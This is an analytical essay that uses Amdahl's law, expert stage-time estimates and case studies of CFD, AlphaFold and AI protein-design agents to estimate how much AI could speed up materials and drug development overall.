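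Zasocitinib is a good example of what computing can do in drug design. It blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill already on the market, so researchers knew that blocking this protein worked in people, and they needed a better molecule to do it. Approval would show that AI can help design an effective drug. Showing a speedup would also require comparing zasocitinib's development time, and the failure rate of AI-designed drugs, with those of similar drugs.

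### The warning about materials

Jogalekar told the story of drug design because Scientific American had just run a cover story with a similar promise about materials. The story's authors expected a golden age in which supercomputers would screen thousands of compounds and help make new materials faster. The article gave him "disturbing feelings of déjà vu" for two main reasons.

One obstacle was that a compound can crystallize in dozens of structures whose energies differ by less than the error in the calculation, so the computer may pick the wrong structure and predict the wrong properties. The other was that a useful material must meet many requirements at once. An alloy for cars must be light, cheap, stable in heat and harmless to the environment. If a candidate had a one-in-three chance of meeting each requirement, and the chances were independent, only one candidate in 81 would meet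 all four.

He has been largely right about crystal structures, as the disordered compounds from the A-Lab and MatterGen showed, but he was too pessimistic about the speed of screening. He doubted that quantum calculations could ever run fast enough, and suggested faster models fitted to experimental data as one alternative. Researchers now use similar machine-learning models, though they mostly fit them to DFT results. Predicting how a protein folds, which he listed as an unsolved problem in drug design, was also solved within seven years. Decades of failure to solve a problem by computer are therefore weak evidence that it will stay unsolved for another decade.

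### Why wind tunnels stayed open

A computational fluid dynamics (CFD) program divides the air around an aircraft into small cells and solves the equations of motion for the air in each one. In 1975 Dean Chapman of NASA and his colleagues Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle predicted that computers would displace wind tunnels. Their prediction is the most successful of the older promises, although wind tunnels are still in use.

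Boeing tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for the 767, an airliner of the early 1980s. For the 7E7, which became the 787, Boeing (2003) expected to need no more than a dozen, because engineers could try out the others on a computer. A year later, Boeing (2004) cited as many as 60 in the past and fewer than a dozen this time. These are company forecasts made before the design was finished, but they suggest a four- to fivefold cut in the number of wings tested.

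CFD worked this well because engineers used it where the theory was strong. When an airliner cruises, air flows smoothly along the wing, and approximate equations describe the flow accurately. Engineers could also check the best designs in a wind tunnel before anyone built an aircraft, and use the results to correct the software. In 2009 NASA consulted experts from industry, universities and government, who agreed that for cruise, designers by then used tunnels only for final checks (Malik and Bushnell, 2012, *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*).

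Cruise is only a small part of what an aircraft has to do. In a steep climb or a hard turn, air breaks away from the wing in turbulent swirls, which are much harder to calculate. Halving the width of the cells takes 16 times the computing power, because there are eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps. Computers became about ten million times faster between the early 1960s and the NASA study, which is enough to make the cells only about 56 times narrower. The experts thought computers would need more than 20 more years of improvement before designers could calculate such turbulence accurately enough from basic equations.

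In *After 40 Years Why Hasn’t the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (2010), Kraft wrote that a new aircraft needed as many wind tunnel hours as 20 years earlier, even though the tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. One reason was that computerized flight controls need very detailed data on how the aircraft responds. Kraft worked at a US Air Force test centre and had an interest in keeping tunnels open, but he also described many cases where computational fluid dynamics (CFD) had saved money or made flight tests safer.

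NASA's Langley Research Center closed 22 wind tunnels between 1980 and 2012. CFD was partly responsible, but so were rising maintenance costs, fewer new aircraft programmes, and a decision to start charging researchers for tunnel time. The closures therefore don't measure CFD's success. In December 2025 NASA and Boeing were still using a tunnel to test a long, thin wing held up by struts. Testing an unusual shape makes sense because engineers have less past data to check the software against.

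Kraft estimated that even doing away with wind tunnels would save only a fraction of 1% of the cost of developing an aircraft. Problems that appear late take far more money and time. Flight tests of a military aircraft reveal ten structural flaws on average, and fixing one can cost up to $1 billion and take a year or more. Although Boeing tested fewer wings for the 787, the aircraft took more than seven years to go from launch to airline service, compared with about four for the 767. The delays came mainly from trouble with its suppliers and its new composite structure.

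### AlphaFold and the almost free step

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994 researchers have run a contest called CASP, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, scored nearly 90 in 2020. The judges had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental measurement. DeepMind made 365,000 predicted structures freely available in July 2021 and, a year later, more than 200 million.

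This let economists measure what happens when a slow step comes to take almost no effort. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, first checked whether laboratories had stopped measuring structures. They counted 61,638 structures that researchers submitted to the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates, and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's release. Experts may have kept measuring because they prefer the work they trained for, but predictions also have limits. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default state, while a drug designer may need to see the protein with a drug attached. An earlier comparison found that AlphaFold had misplaced about 10% of the amino acids whose positions it predicted with very high confidence.

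AlphaFold made it easier to determine protein structures by experiment. Most X-ray studies of proteins use molecular replacement, a shortcut in which researchers interpret the data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, proteins without such a match were about 40 percentage points less likely to benefit from the shortcut. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points. Researchers started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures they solved this way for proteins without a match.

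Hill and Stein then looked at research that uses protein structures. Of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% already had a measured structure, so predictions added little for those and a great deal for the rest. The economists compared the growth in papers on the two groups:

relative change = (*U*₂ ÷ *U*₁) ÷ (*S*₂ ÷ *S*₁) − 1

*U* is the number of papers a year on previously unsolved proteins and *S* the number on solved ones, before (1) and after (2) the release. Both counts exclude papers that reported structures. The relative increase was 16 to 25% over the whole period after the release, and 35 to 40% by 2024. The two counts had followed similar trends before the release, and papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, so AlphaFold is the likely cause of the increase.

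This is a change in what scientists study, and the total number of papers may have grown less. If researchers switched from solved to unsolved proteins, *U* would rise, *S* would fall, and the relative change would be positive even with no extra papers. If AlphaFold instead left research on solved proteins unchanged, an increase of 16 to 25% for the unsolved group would raise the total by only about 6 to 14%, because each solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one before the release. Paper output would then have sped up by a factor of roughly 1.1, even though getting a protein's structure now took almost no effort.

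Further along, in early drug research, Hill and Stein found no effect of AlphaFold so far. This research tests whether small molecules bind to a protein, and the number of published tests on unsolved proteins did not rise relative to tests on other proteins in the three years after AlphaFold's release. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. As many as 4,500 human proteins might respond to drugs, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them, so a shortage of targets does not explain the result. A more likely explanation is that researchers must first learn what a protein does in a disease. Papers on the role of unsolved proteins in disease have increased, so drug research may follow.

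### Other estimates of AlphaFold's effect

Some studies report larger effects. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) reports that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45 to 49% more measured structures than other structural biologists, but publish only 2.5% more papers. Patents are also 23 to 34% more likely to cite their work. The study, which Google DeepMind supported, adjusts for differences between the groups but cannot rule out that productive researchers adopted the tool sooner. That may be why the gain for individual users is so large while the total for the field hardly moved. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the result as an increase in "novel" structures, but the 45 to 49% figure covers all the structures submitted.

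Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, they estimate that submissions of measured structures rose by 41% in total, and follow-up studies of already measured proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. These estimates are compatible with a flat total across all proteins, because they compare some proteins with others and could partly reflect researchers moving work between them.

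Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold is leading researchers to study less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found that the unsolved proteins researchers chose to measure were closer to known ones than before. But Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of new structures from unfamiliar groups of proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than the old trend implied.

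Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past, so another change around 2021 could have affected their result, although they found no such break among papers that don't cite AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other, so they would miss an effect that helped all proteins equally. Both papers describe a change in the direction of research much more clearly than a change in its overall pace.

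### Theory, tests and the share of the work

The table compares the cases on three points that seem to explain most of the difference.

| What computers were to speed up | Theory or data behind the calculation | Way of checking the answer | Share of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug molecule | Fair for binding to a protein, poor for effects on a patient | Poor laboratory tests, then years of human trials | Small |
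| Choosing a wing shape for cruise | Well-understood equations and decades of data | Wind tunnels that engineers trust | Small |
| Finding a protein's structure | Measured structures and the sequences of related proteins | Comparison with unpublished measurements | All of structure prediction, but little of drug development |

Enough data can make up for weak theory. AlphaFold's developers lacked a complete physical account of folding, but they could train it on the Protein Data Bank. CASP gave everyone an inexpensive test that was hard to game, because the teams could not see the answers. Drug designers have no equivalent test for the question they care about most, whether a molecule will help patients.

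How much faster structure measurement speeds up the arrival of a drug also depends on how much other work remains. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and measuring the structure of its target takes one of them. Getting the structure instantly would speed up development by a factor of 12 ÷ 11, or 1.09. Saquinavir, the first drug of its type against HIV, came to market unusually quickly because regulators gave AIDS drugs priority. Even so, the FDA approved it in 1995, six years after researchers published the structure of the protein it blocks. Getting that structure instantly could have shortened the work before 1989, but the six years after publication would have remained.

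Materials projects share features with all these cases. Adjusting a familiar alloy with CALPHAD is like designing a wing for cruise, because the models rest on decades of measurements and a small melt provides a quick check. Qualifying a new material is more like a drug trial, because short tests can give misleading results. If Scannell's argument also applies to materials, a more reliable short test for creep or battery ageing could help new materials more than another million candidates would.

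## Calculating the whole speedup from the speedup of each step

The calculation that gave a speedup of 1.09 for a 12-year drug project works for any project whose steps follow one another. If we know how long each step takes for a typical material, we can calculate how much a faster step would speed up the whole project, and which steps would have to speed up to meet a promise of twofold or tenfold faster development.

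### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced this problem in the 1960s, when they considered building machines with many processors. Some parts of a program can run on all the processors at once, but others have to run in order. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that the second kind would limit the gain. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law and write it as

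*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *S* is the speedup of the whole job, *p* is the share of the original time that the improved step took, and *s* is the speedup of that step. If the job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the formula.

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so *S* cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives an example from chip design with made-up numbers. If engineers spend 20% of their time writing the design code and AI does this 20 times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1.235. Even if the code took no time to write, the speedup would be only 1.25.

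For a project with several stages, it is easier to work with the stage times directly:

*S* = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) ÷ (*t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ)

Each *t* is the original length of a stage, and each *s* is that stage's speedup, which is 1 if the stage hasn't changed. The numerator is the old total time and the denominator is the new total time, so *S* is the end-to-end speedup.

Doubling a stage's speed saves half its time, and all further improvements together can save only the other half. So a hundredfold speedup often saves little more time than a tenfold one.

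### What the experts estimated

The fullest set of stage times comes from RTI, a research institute that NIST hired to estimate what the MGI could be worth. Scott, Walsh and colleagues interviewed 121 experts, nearly all from industry, for *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (2018). They asked how long each of NIST's four stages takes, what it costs per year, and how many projects go on to the next. They also asked for the same figures in an imagined future with better infrastructure, such as shared data, design software, and better methods for scaling up production and checking quality. Eighty experts gave numbers for the present and 70 for the future.

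| Stage | Years now | Years with better infrastructure | Stage speedup | Yearly cost per project now (design = 1) | Projects that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1 | 29%, rising to 42% |
| Development | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 48%, rising to 60% |
| Manufacturing | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 16.5 | 72%, rising to 80% |
| Deployment | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 11.9 | Last stage |

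The average time to market would fall from 10.2 years to 6.6, an end-to-end speedup of about 1.5. (The rounded stage times add up to 10.1.) The MGI had promised a speedup of at least 2, but design was the only stage the experts expected to take about half as long as before. They also expected better data and software to shorten the later stages, which would account for 2.3 of the 3.5 years saved.

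Every figure in the table is an average of experts' estimates. Nobody timed a set of projects from start to finish, and the improved infrastructure did not exist. The estimates for the present are probably more reliable because they draw on experience, although only 51 experts estimated how long deployment takes. The estimates for the future may be too optimistic, because the experts' companies stood to benefit from data and software that the government would pay for. Scott and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each figure, such as 2.1 to 3.2 years for design, but these intervals reflect only how much the experts disagreed and would not reveal an error that most of them shared.

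The average also hides large differences between industries. New chemicals took about 5 years, and new materials for computers and electronics took 12.5.

### Twice as fast overall

On these figures, a program that designed materials instantly would cut the average from 10.1 years to 7.5, an end-to-end speedup of 1.35. Using either end of the confidence interval for design gives a speedup of 1.3 or 1.4.

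Making both design and development ten times faster would be enough to double the overall speed. Together they would take about 0.6 years instead of 5.6, and the total would fall to just over 5 years. The MGI's promise could therefore be met without any change to manufacturing or deployment, but laboratory work would have to speed up as much as the calculations, because development consists largely of making and testing samples.

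Ferrium M54, the Navy's hook-shank steel, spent a much smaller share of its time in the early stages than the average material. NIST counts about 8 months of design, 28 of development, 54 of manufacturing and 16 of deployment, or 106 in all. The table shows how the same improvements would affect both.

| Change | End-to-end speedup, average material | End-to-end speedup, M54 |
|---|---|---|
| Design takes no time | 1.35 | 1.08 |
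| Design and development are 10 times faster | 2.0 | 1.44 |
| Design and development take no time | 2.2 | 1.51 |
| Manufacturing and deployment are twice as fast | 1.29 | 1.49 |

Doubling the speed of M54's last two stages would have saved almost as much time as eliminating the first two. As design tools improve, other companies will also have little design time left to save. Making the average material's design stage ten times faster saves 2.3 years, but a further tenfold speedup saves less than three months.

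The formula can also be used to work out how much faster each step must become to meet a promised overall speedup. A tenfold end-to-end speedup would bring the average material to market in about a year. Manufacturing and deployment now take 4.5 years, so they would have to become about 4.5 times faster even if design and development took no time. None of the experts' averages for the later stages is close to that. A forecaster assessing a tenfold promise should therefore ask how manufacturing would speed up.

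### The same calculation for biology

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied the idea to an invented three-year research project. It has 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are time that nobody can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. They calculate

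total time = (compressible time ÷ speedup) + fixed time

For very advanced AI, they assume that thinking becomes 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The fixed three months go from 8% of the project to 83%. Further improvements in AI could not raise the speedup above 12, which is 36 months divided by 3.

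The result depends heavily on the laboratory figure. If laboratory work became only twice as fast, the project would take 7.7 months and the speedup would be 4.7. The factor of 25 comes from studies such as one in which a chemistry robot did 688 experiments in eight days, roughly 40 times as many as a person could. But the robot handled 16 samples at once, and Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that such gains come mainly from working in parallel and around the clock. A project that needs one experiment's result before starting the next would gain much less. Hebenstreit's team also asked eight senior researchers about the assumptions, and seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. One pointed to a study that measured an effect three months after treatment, which must take at least three months.

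Amdahl's law can also limit how much AI speeds up thinking. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) treats the fixed part of a job as the share of decisions that AI cannot predict from what it already knows and that a person must therefore make. If that share is a tenth, the work can go at most ten times faster, just enough for Amodei's century of biology in a decade. Liang considers that forecast consistent with the model, although the model leaves out laboratory work and clinical trials. The model's weak point is its assumption that people must make all the novel decisions. Liang accepts that the limit could disappear if AI learned during a task or set its own goals.

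The limit will also differ between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first, because other sciences must first find faster ways to check results. Those subjects have a larger *p* in the formula.

### Faster projects or more projects

End-to-end speedup measures how much sooner one material arrives. A government may care more about how many materials arrive each year, which can rise even if no project gets shorter.

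One reason is that many projects fail. The experts estimated that 29% of projects now get from design to development, 48% of those get to manufacturing, and 72% of those get to deployment, so about 10% of all projects reach deployment. Scott and colleagues estimate that companies must start 9.8 projects for each material they deploy. With better infrastructure, that number would fall to 5.0. A company that kept starting the same number of projects would then deploy about twice as many materials, even if each took as long as before.

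Companies could also use cheap design to start more projects, but those projects would need money for the later stages. A year of manufacturing trials costs 16.5 times as much as a year of design. The next table gives the cost of each stage per material deployed, including the cost of projects that fail. One unit is the cost of a year of design for one project.

| Stage | Cost per material deployed | Share of the total |
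|---|---|---|
| Design | 25.9 | 19% |
| Development | 33.3 | 25% |
| Manufacturing | 46.4 | 34% |
| Deployment | 29.8 | 22% |

Amdahl's law applies to money as well as time. If design became free and nothing else changed, the cost of a material would fall from 135.4 units to 109.5, and the same budget would pay for 1.24 times as many materials. If development became free too, it would pay for 1.78 times as many. If predictions also became so good that no project failed in manufacturing, the budget would pay for only about 2.2 times as many, because each material would still need its own production trials and introduction into a product.

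These limits are slightly too strict because money spent early is tied up for longer. When Scott and colleagues include an 8% annual return that investors could have earned elsewhere, design's share of the total cost rises from 19% to 26%. Development and the later stages still account for the other 74%.

The experts' full scenario, in which every stage becomes quicker, cheaper and less likely to fail, would cut spending per material by 65%. The same budget would then produce nearly three times as many materials, although each would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. A press release could honestly cite either number. The MGI promised shorter times, so it should be scored on the smaller number. Amodei's forecast is about the amount of progress in a decade, so the larger number fits it better.

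Extra projects also take time to produce results. If a company doubled the number of projects it started this year and each took ten years, the first additional material would arrive a decade from now. For a forecast of more progress within five or ten years to come true, projects must therefore become shorter as well as more numerous, unless the work is already well advanced.

### Overlapping stages

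Adding up stage times gives the right total only if each stage begins when the previous one ends. Scott and colleagues assumed this to keep their interviews short, but real projects often overlap their stages. If QuesTek had begun production trials of M54 a year before development ended, it would have saved 12 months without doing any task faster, compared with the 8 months it could have saved by designing the steel instantly.

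When steps overlap, speeding one up may also fail to shorten the project. Suppose a new alloy needs three years of testing, during which the engine it is for is also being designed, and the design takes five years. Halving the testing time would not make the engine fly any sooner. As Wang points out, the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. To find it, a forecaster needs to know when each task was done, how long it took and what it had to wait for.

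### Tests that nobody has to repeat

Calculations that assume each stage takes a fixed time can also underestimate the speedup. A good prediction may take a minute to make during design but save months of testing, because the team fails less often. If each round of testing has a probability *q* of success, and the rounds are independent, a team needs 1/*q* rounds on average. Raising *q* from 50% to 80% cuts the average from 2 rounds to 1.25, which makes testing 1.6 times faster even though each round takes just as long.

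Scott and colleagues found that experts expected most of the benefit in testing to come from companies wasting less time and metal on failed tests. Customers would still require about the same number of successful tests. Sometimes a team can skip a step, as GE did when it trusted its models enough to go straight to full-scale batches of a turbine-blade alloy.

Wang's chip example, which again uses invented numbers, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a design change takes 100 hours, with 20 spent writing the code, 10 coordinating and 70 checking the result. Writing the code 20 times faster cuts the total to 81 hours, a speedup of 1.2. If engineers could also show that three-quarters of their earlier checks were still valid, the total would fall to 32.5 hours, a speedup of 3.1, even with 4 hours of extra record-keeping. They would have to repeat all the checks if a change affected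 the whole chip. Still, a forecaster who assumes that AI will speed up only design could miss most of its effect.

### Queues and higher goals

Speeding up one step can lengthen the wait for the next. A laboratory with ten fatigue machines and tests that last nine days on average can finish about eight tests a week. If its chemists propose seven candidates a week, the machines keep up. If new software proposes 20 a week and the laboratory accepts them all, the queue grows by about 12 a week. After a year, a new candidate would wait more than a year and a half for its test. The laboratory can avoid this by testing only the best candidates, but then the software's value depends on how well it ranks candidates, and proposing more of them adds little.

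Companies may also change their goals. The experts told Scott and colleagues that their companies would use better tools partly to attempt projects they would not otherwise have tried. One said that with better infrastructure, a company developing lighter engine alloys would probably spend as much as before and get a lighter, more durable alloy. The experts' answers imply that better materials and new products would be worth about $151 billion a year, compared with $56 billion from cheaper and quicker research. Both figures are rough, but the first is clearly larger.

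If companies behave this way, time to market could stay the same even if the tools work well. A speedup compares the time needed to reach the same result, but here the result would have improved. This might explain part of the MGI's poor results, although nobody has measured how much. A fair test would measure how long it takes to develop a material no better than the best of 2011, but few companies would pay to develop one.

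## Adjusting the record for what AI does differently

The formula for end-to-end speedup needs a number for each stage, and we can take those numbers from the record only if AI resembles earlier tools. People who see AI as one more tool like CALPHAD would reuse the old speedups, while those who think it can replace the people who used those tools would discard most of the old speedups, and there is good evidence for both views.

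### Why AI might do much better

Each earlier tool sped up one operation. A DFT program calculated energies, but a person had to choose the compound, prepare the input, notice when a run had crashed and decide what to do with the result. AI agents, programs that work toward a goal over many steps, can take over much of this work. They can read papers, plan, write code, operate instruments and keep track of a project. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that carries out complex materials simulations from start to finish, which should let many more researchers run them.

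The Argonne agents only run calculations, but the later stages also require people to think. An engineer works out why a forging cracked, a metallurgist decides which heat treatment to try next, and someone writes the qualification report. No earlier tool could help with all of these tasks. GE's heat treatment for titanium aluminide, which worked around suppliers' trouble with aluminium content, is the kind of idea a capable AI might have produced sooner. AI's potential to help with this thinking seems the best argument for a large adjustment, because the old tools did least in those stages.

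Most forecasts about AI have been too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of good predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, which matters when weighing Amodei's forecasts.

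Even people who follow AI for a living have trouble predicting how fast it will improve. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at the evaluation organisation METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. That was her middle estimate. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

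Kinniment and colleagues report that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the pace held, models would manage tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, by the autumn of 2028. But these are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Choosing which alloy to spend a decade developing takes judgement closer to that needed for designing such tests than for fixing a bug.

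AI research hints at what happens to a whole field when nearly all the work is digital. METR spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the findings and adds that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so the evidence is hard to check. The estimate is still a useful comparison for forecasts about fields that need furnaces and test bars, which AI research does not.

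### Agents at work on real samples

The best recent trial of an AI agent in laboratory science comes from protein design. A binder is a small protein that latches on to a target protein, as many modern medicines do. Designing one for a new target has usually taken a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how its models designed binders alone in 24- or 48-hour sessions, using the field's existing specialist design programs. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs.

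The designs included binders for 14 of the 15 targets. With one target per session, 35% of the designs bound, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but outside laboratories took the measurements, and the company published the prompts and data. It also reported the failures, including that none of 90 designs for one large, smooth bacterial protein was a confirmed success.

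Making and testing the proteins still took weeks. If design and testing used to take four weeks each, cutting design to two days would shorten the total from 56 days to 30, a speedup of about 1.9 times. The higher success rate would save more money than time, because a laboratory can test dozens of designs at once. Anthropic itself writes that much of the effort to speed up drug development has more to do with "policy and operational bottlenecks" than with scientific ability.

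In the same post, Anthropic describes a smaller test in which it gave Claude the raw files from a contract laboratory's analysis of a compound. Claude identified the compound's hydrogen atoms in 23 minutes and measured its purity in 19, and its results matched the laboratory's. According to the laboratory's records, an operator spent only about two minutes processing each hydrogen spectrum, so Claude was slower at the task. But the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, partly because other work came up and partly because staff ran a follow-up check on the third day. An agent that starts work as soon as the data arrive can save days of waiting even if it does nothing faster than a person, and a comparison of task speeds would miss this benefit.

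Most other laboratories have far fewer machines for agents to control. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, says that the experiments robots can do are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Automated laboratories are also expensive.

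### What scientists say has changed

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that is a speedup of about 1.2 for the scientist. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. If the seven hours include checking time, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking keeps about five, and the speedup falls to 1.15.

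In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while 25% had a shrinking one. Forty-four percent said their main bottleneck had moved within the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. A growing backlog is what one would expect if AI sped up thinking but not testing.

The survey has limits. Its respondents came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented, and they estimated their own time savings. Nobody checked the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seemed worth considering, and he was optimistic that AI could help choose which to test. With good selection, the backlog would be an asset. However, about half of the respondents said AI encouraged them towards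 safer projects, which could mean more ideas but smaller ones.

Records of what scientists do with AI show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. Collecting data takes up 28.6% of research time but about 12% of the sessions, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Writing takes up 16% of research time but 32% of the sessions in the ordinary version of Claude. An AI model sorted the sessions into categories. In a test with known answers, it picked the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the details. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's own data, with reading and writing making up over half of the average scientist's scientific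 messages to ChatGPT.

Anthropic's economists then modeled what AI could do if scientists used it wherever it already works. They estimated that AI could replace 27 to 52% of the hours in a research project, with a median of 38%, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Cutting 38% of the hours would make a project 1.6 times as fast. The table gives their estimates, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026), of how much more research the same budget would produce.

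| Field | With today's AI, fully adopted | With all non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |
| Materials science | No figure reported | 3 to 4 times |

The fields differ because researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. The estimates are scenarios, not measurements, and they mostly leave out the cost of equipment and materials. In the last row, which matters most here, a company that sells AI, and whose chief executive predicts a century of progress in biology within a decade, estimates that fully automating the thinking would make materials research three to four times as productive. That estimate covers only research, not later steps such as pouring a 12-ton ingot.

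### Rating thinking and laboratory work separately

Hebenstreit and colleagues, whose hypothetical three-year project was used earlier to calculate overall speedups, based their assumptions on a review of published results. They divided biomedical research into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publishing the paper. Eight are mainly cognitive, and only carrying out the experiment is physical. They defined three levels of AI: none, systems that automate part of the work under human direction, and a future level that needs almost no supervision. They estimated a speedup of about 2 for the middle level, which several systems had reached by 2025. The three-year project uses their limits for the highest level, which are speedups of 100 for thinking and 25 for laboratory work.

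The results behind these figures vary enormously.

| Work | Reported speedup |
|---|---|
| Drug research up to the start of preclinical testing, by industry estimates | 1.3 to 2 |
| Analysing measurements of cells | 2 to 4 |
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic | 75 to 300 |
| Making a set of 20 compounds with a robot | 1.7 |
| Picking out bacterial colonies with a robot | More than 20 |

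The largest speedups come from single tasks, while the one that covers several stages of research is among the smallest. A forecaster could truthfully quote very different speedups even for a single system. One protein engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months for the usual methods, a speedup of 1 to 2 times. Its developers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and running without interruption could cut it to one or two weeks, a speedup of roughly 15 to 50 times.

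Besides questioning the laboratory figure, the eight senior researchers Hebenstreit's team consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up experimental design. They found large gains plausible in writing and reviewing papers, and all eight named the time scientists take to adopt new tools as a critical bottleneck. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and they gave their opinions before the agents of 2026 existed. The study may also understate the potential gains because it deliberately excludes the possibility that simulations will replace experiments.

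The evidence supports adjusting the record differently for each stage. Past speedups in design deserve little weight now, since an agent can do most of what the designer did. The record of manufacturing and deployment deserves a lot of weight, because nobody has yet shown an AI shortening either stage for a new material. Development falls in between, and people who agree on the rest could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give its record.

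### A worked estimate

An estimate should start from what past tools delivered, which was usually far less than their promoters promised. Symyx advertised a hundredfold speedup in the laboratory, but the product with the best-documented dates arrived at most two to four times as fast. ICME was supposed to make development 3 to 10 times as fast in the best cases, but companies typically reported 1.2 to 1.3 times. GE achieved speedups of 2 to 3 times on the alloys it developed fastest. If AI does no better than these tools, a typical project would go about 1.25 times as fast and a very good one about 3 times as fast.

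The next table applies the stage formula to the average times that RTI's experts gave in 2018. The speedups are illustrative guesses for a project that begins in January 2027 and uses AI that keeps improving. Readers can replace them with their own.

| Stage | Years now | Low speedup | Middle speedup | High speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.6 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Development | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
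| Manufacturing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Deployment | 2.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| **New total in years** | 10.1 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| **End-to-end speedup** | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The low figure for design is roughly what the experts expected from better data and software alone. The middle figure applies if agents do the modelling and reading but the team still has to agree on a specification and check a few samples. Design takes about seven weeks at the high figure.

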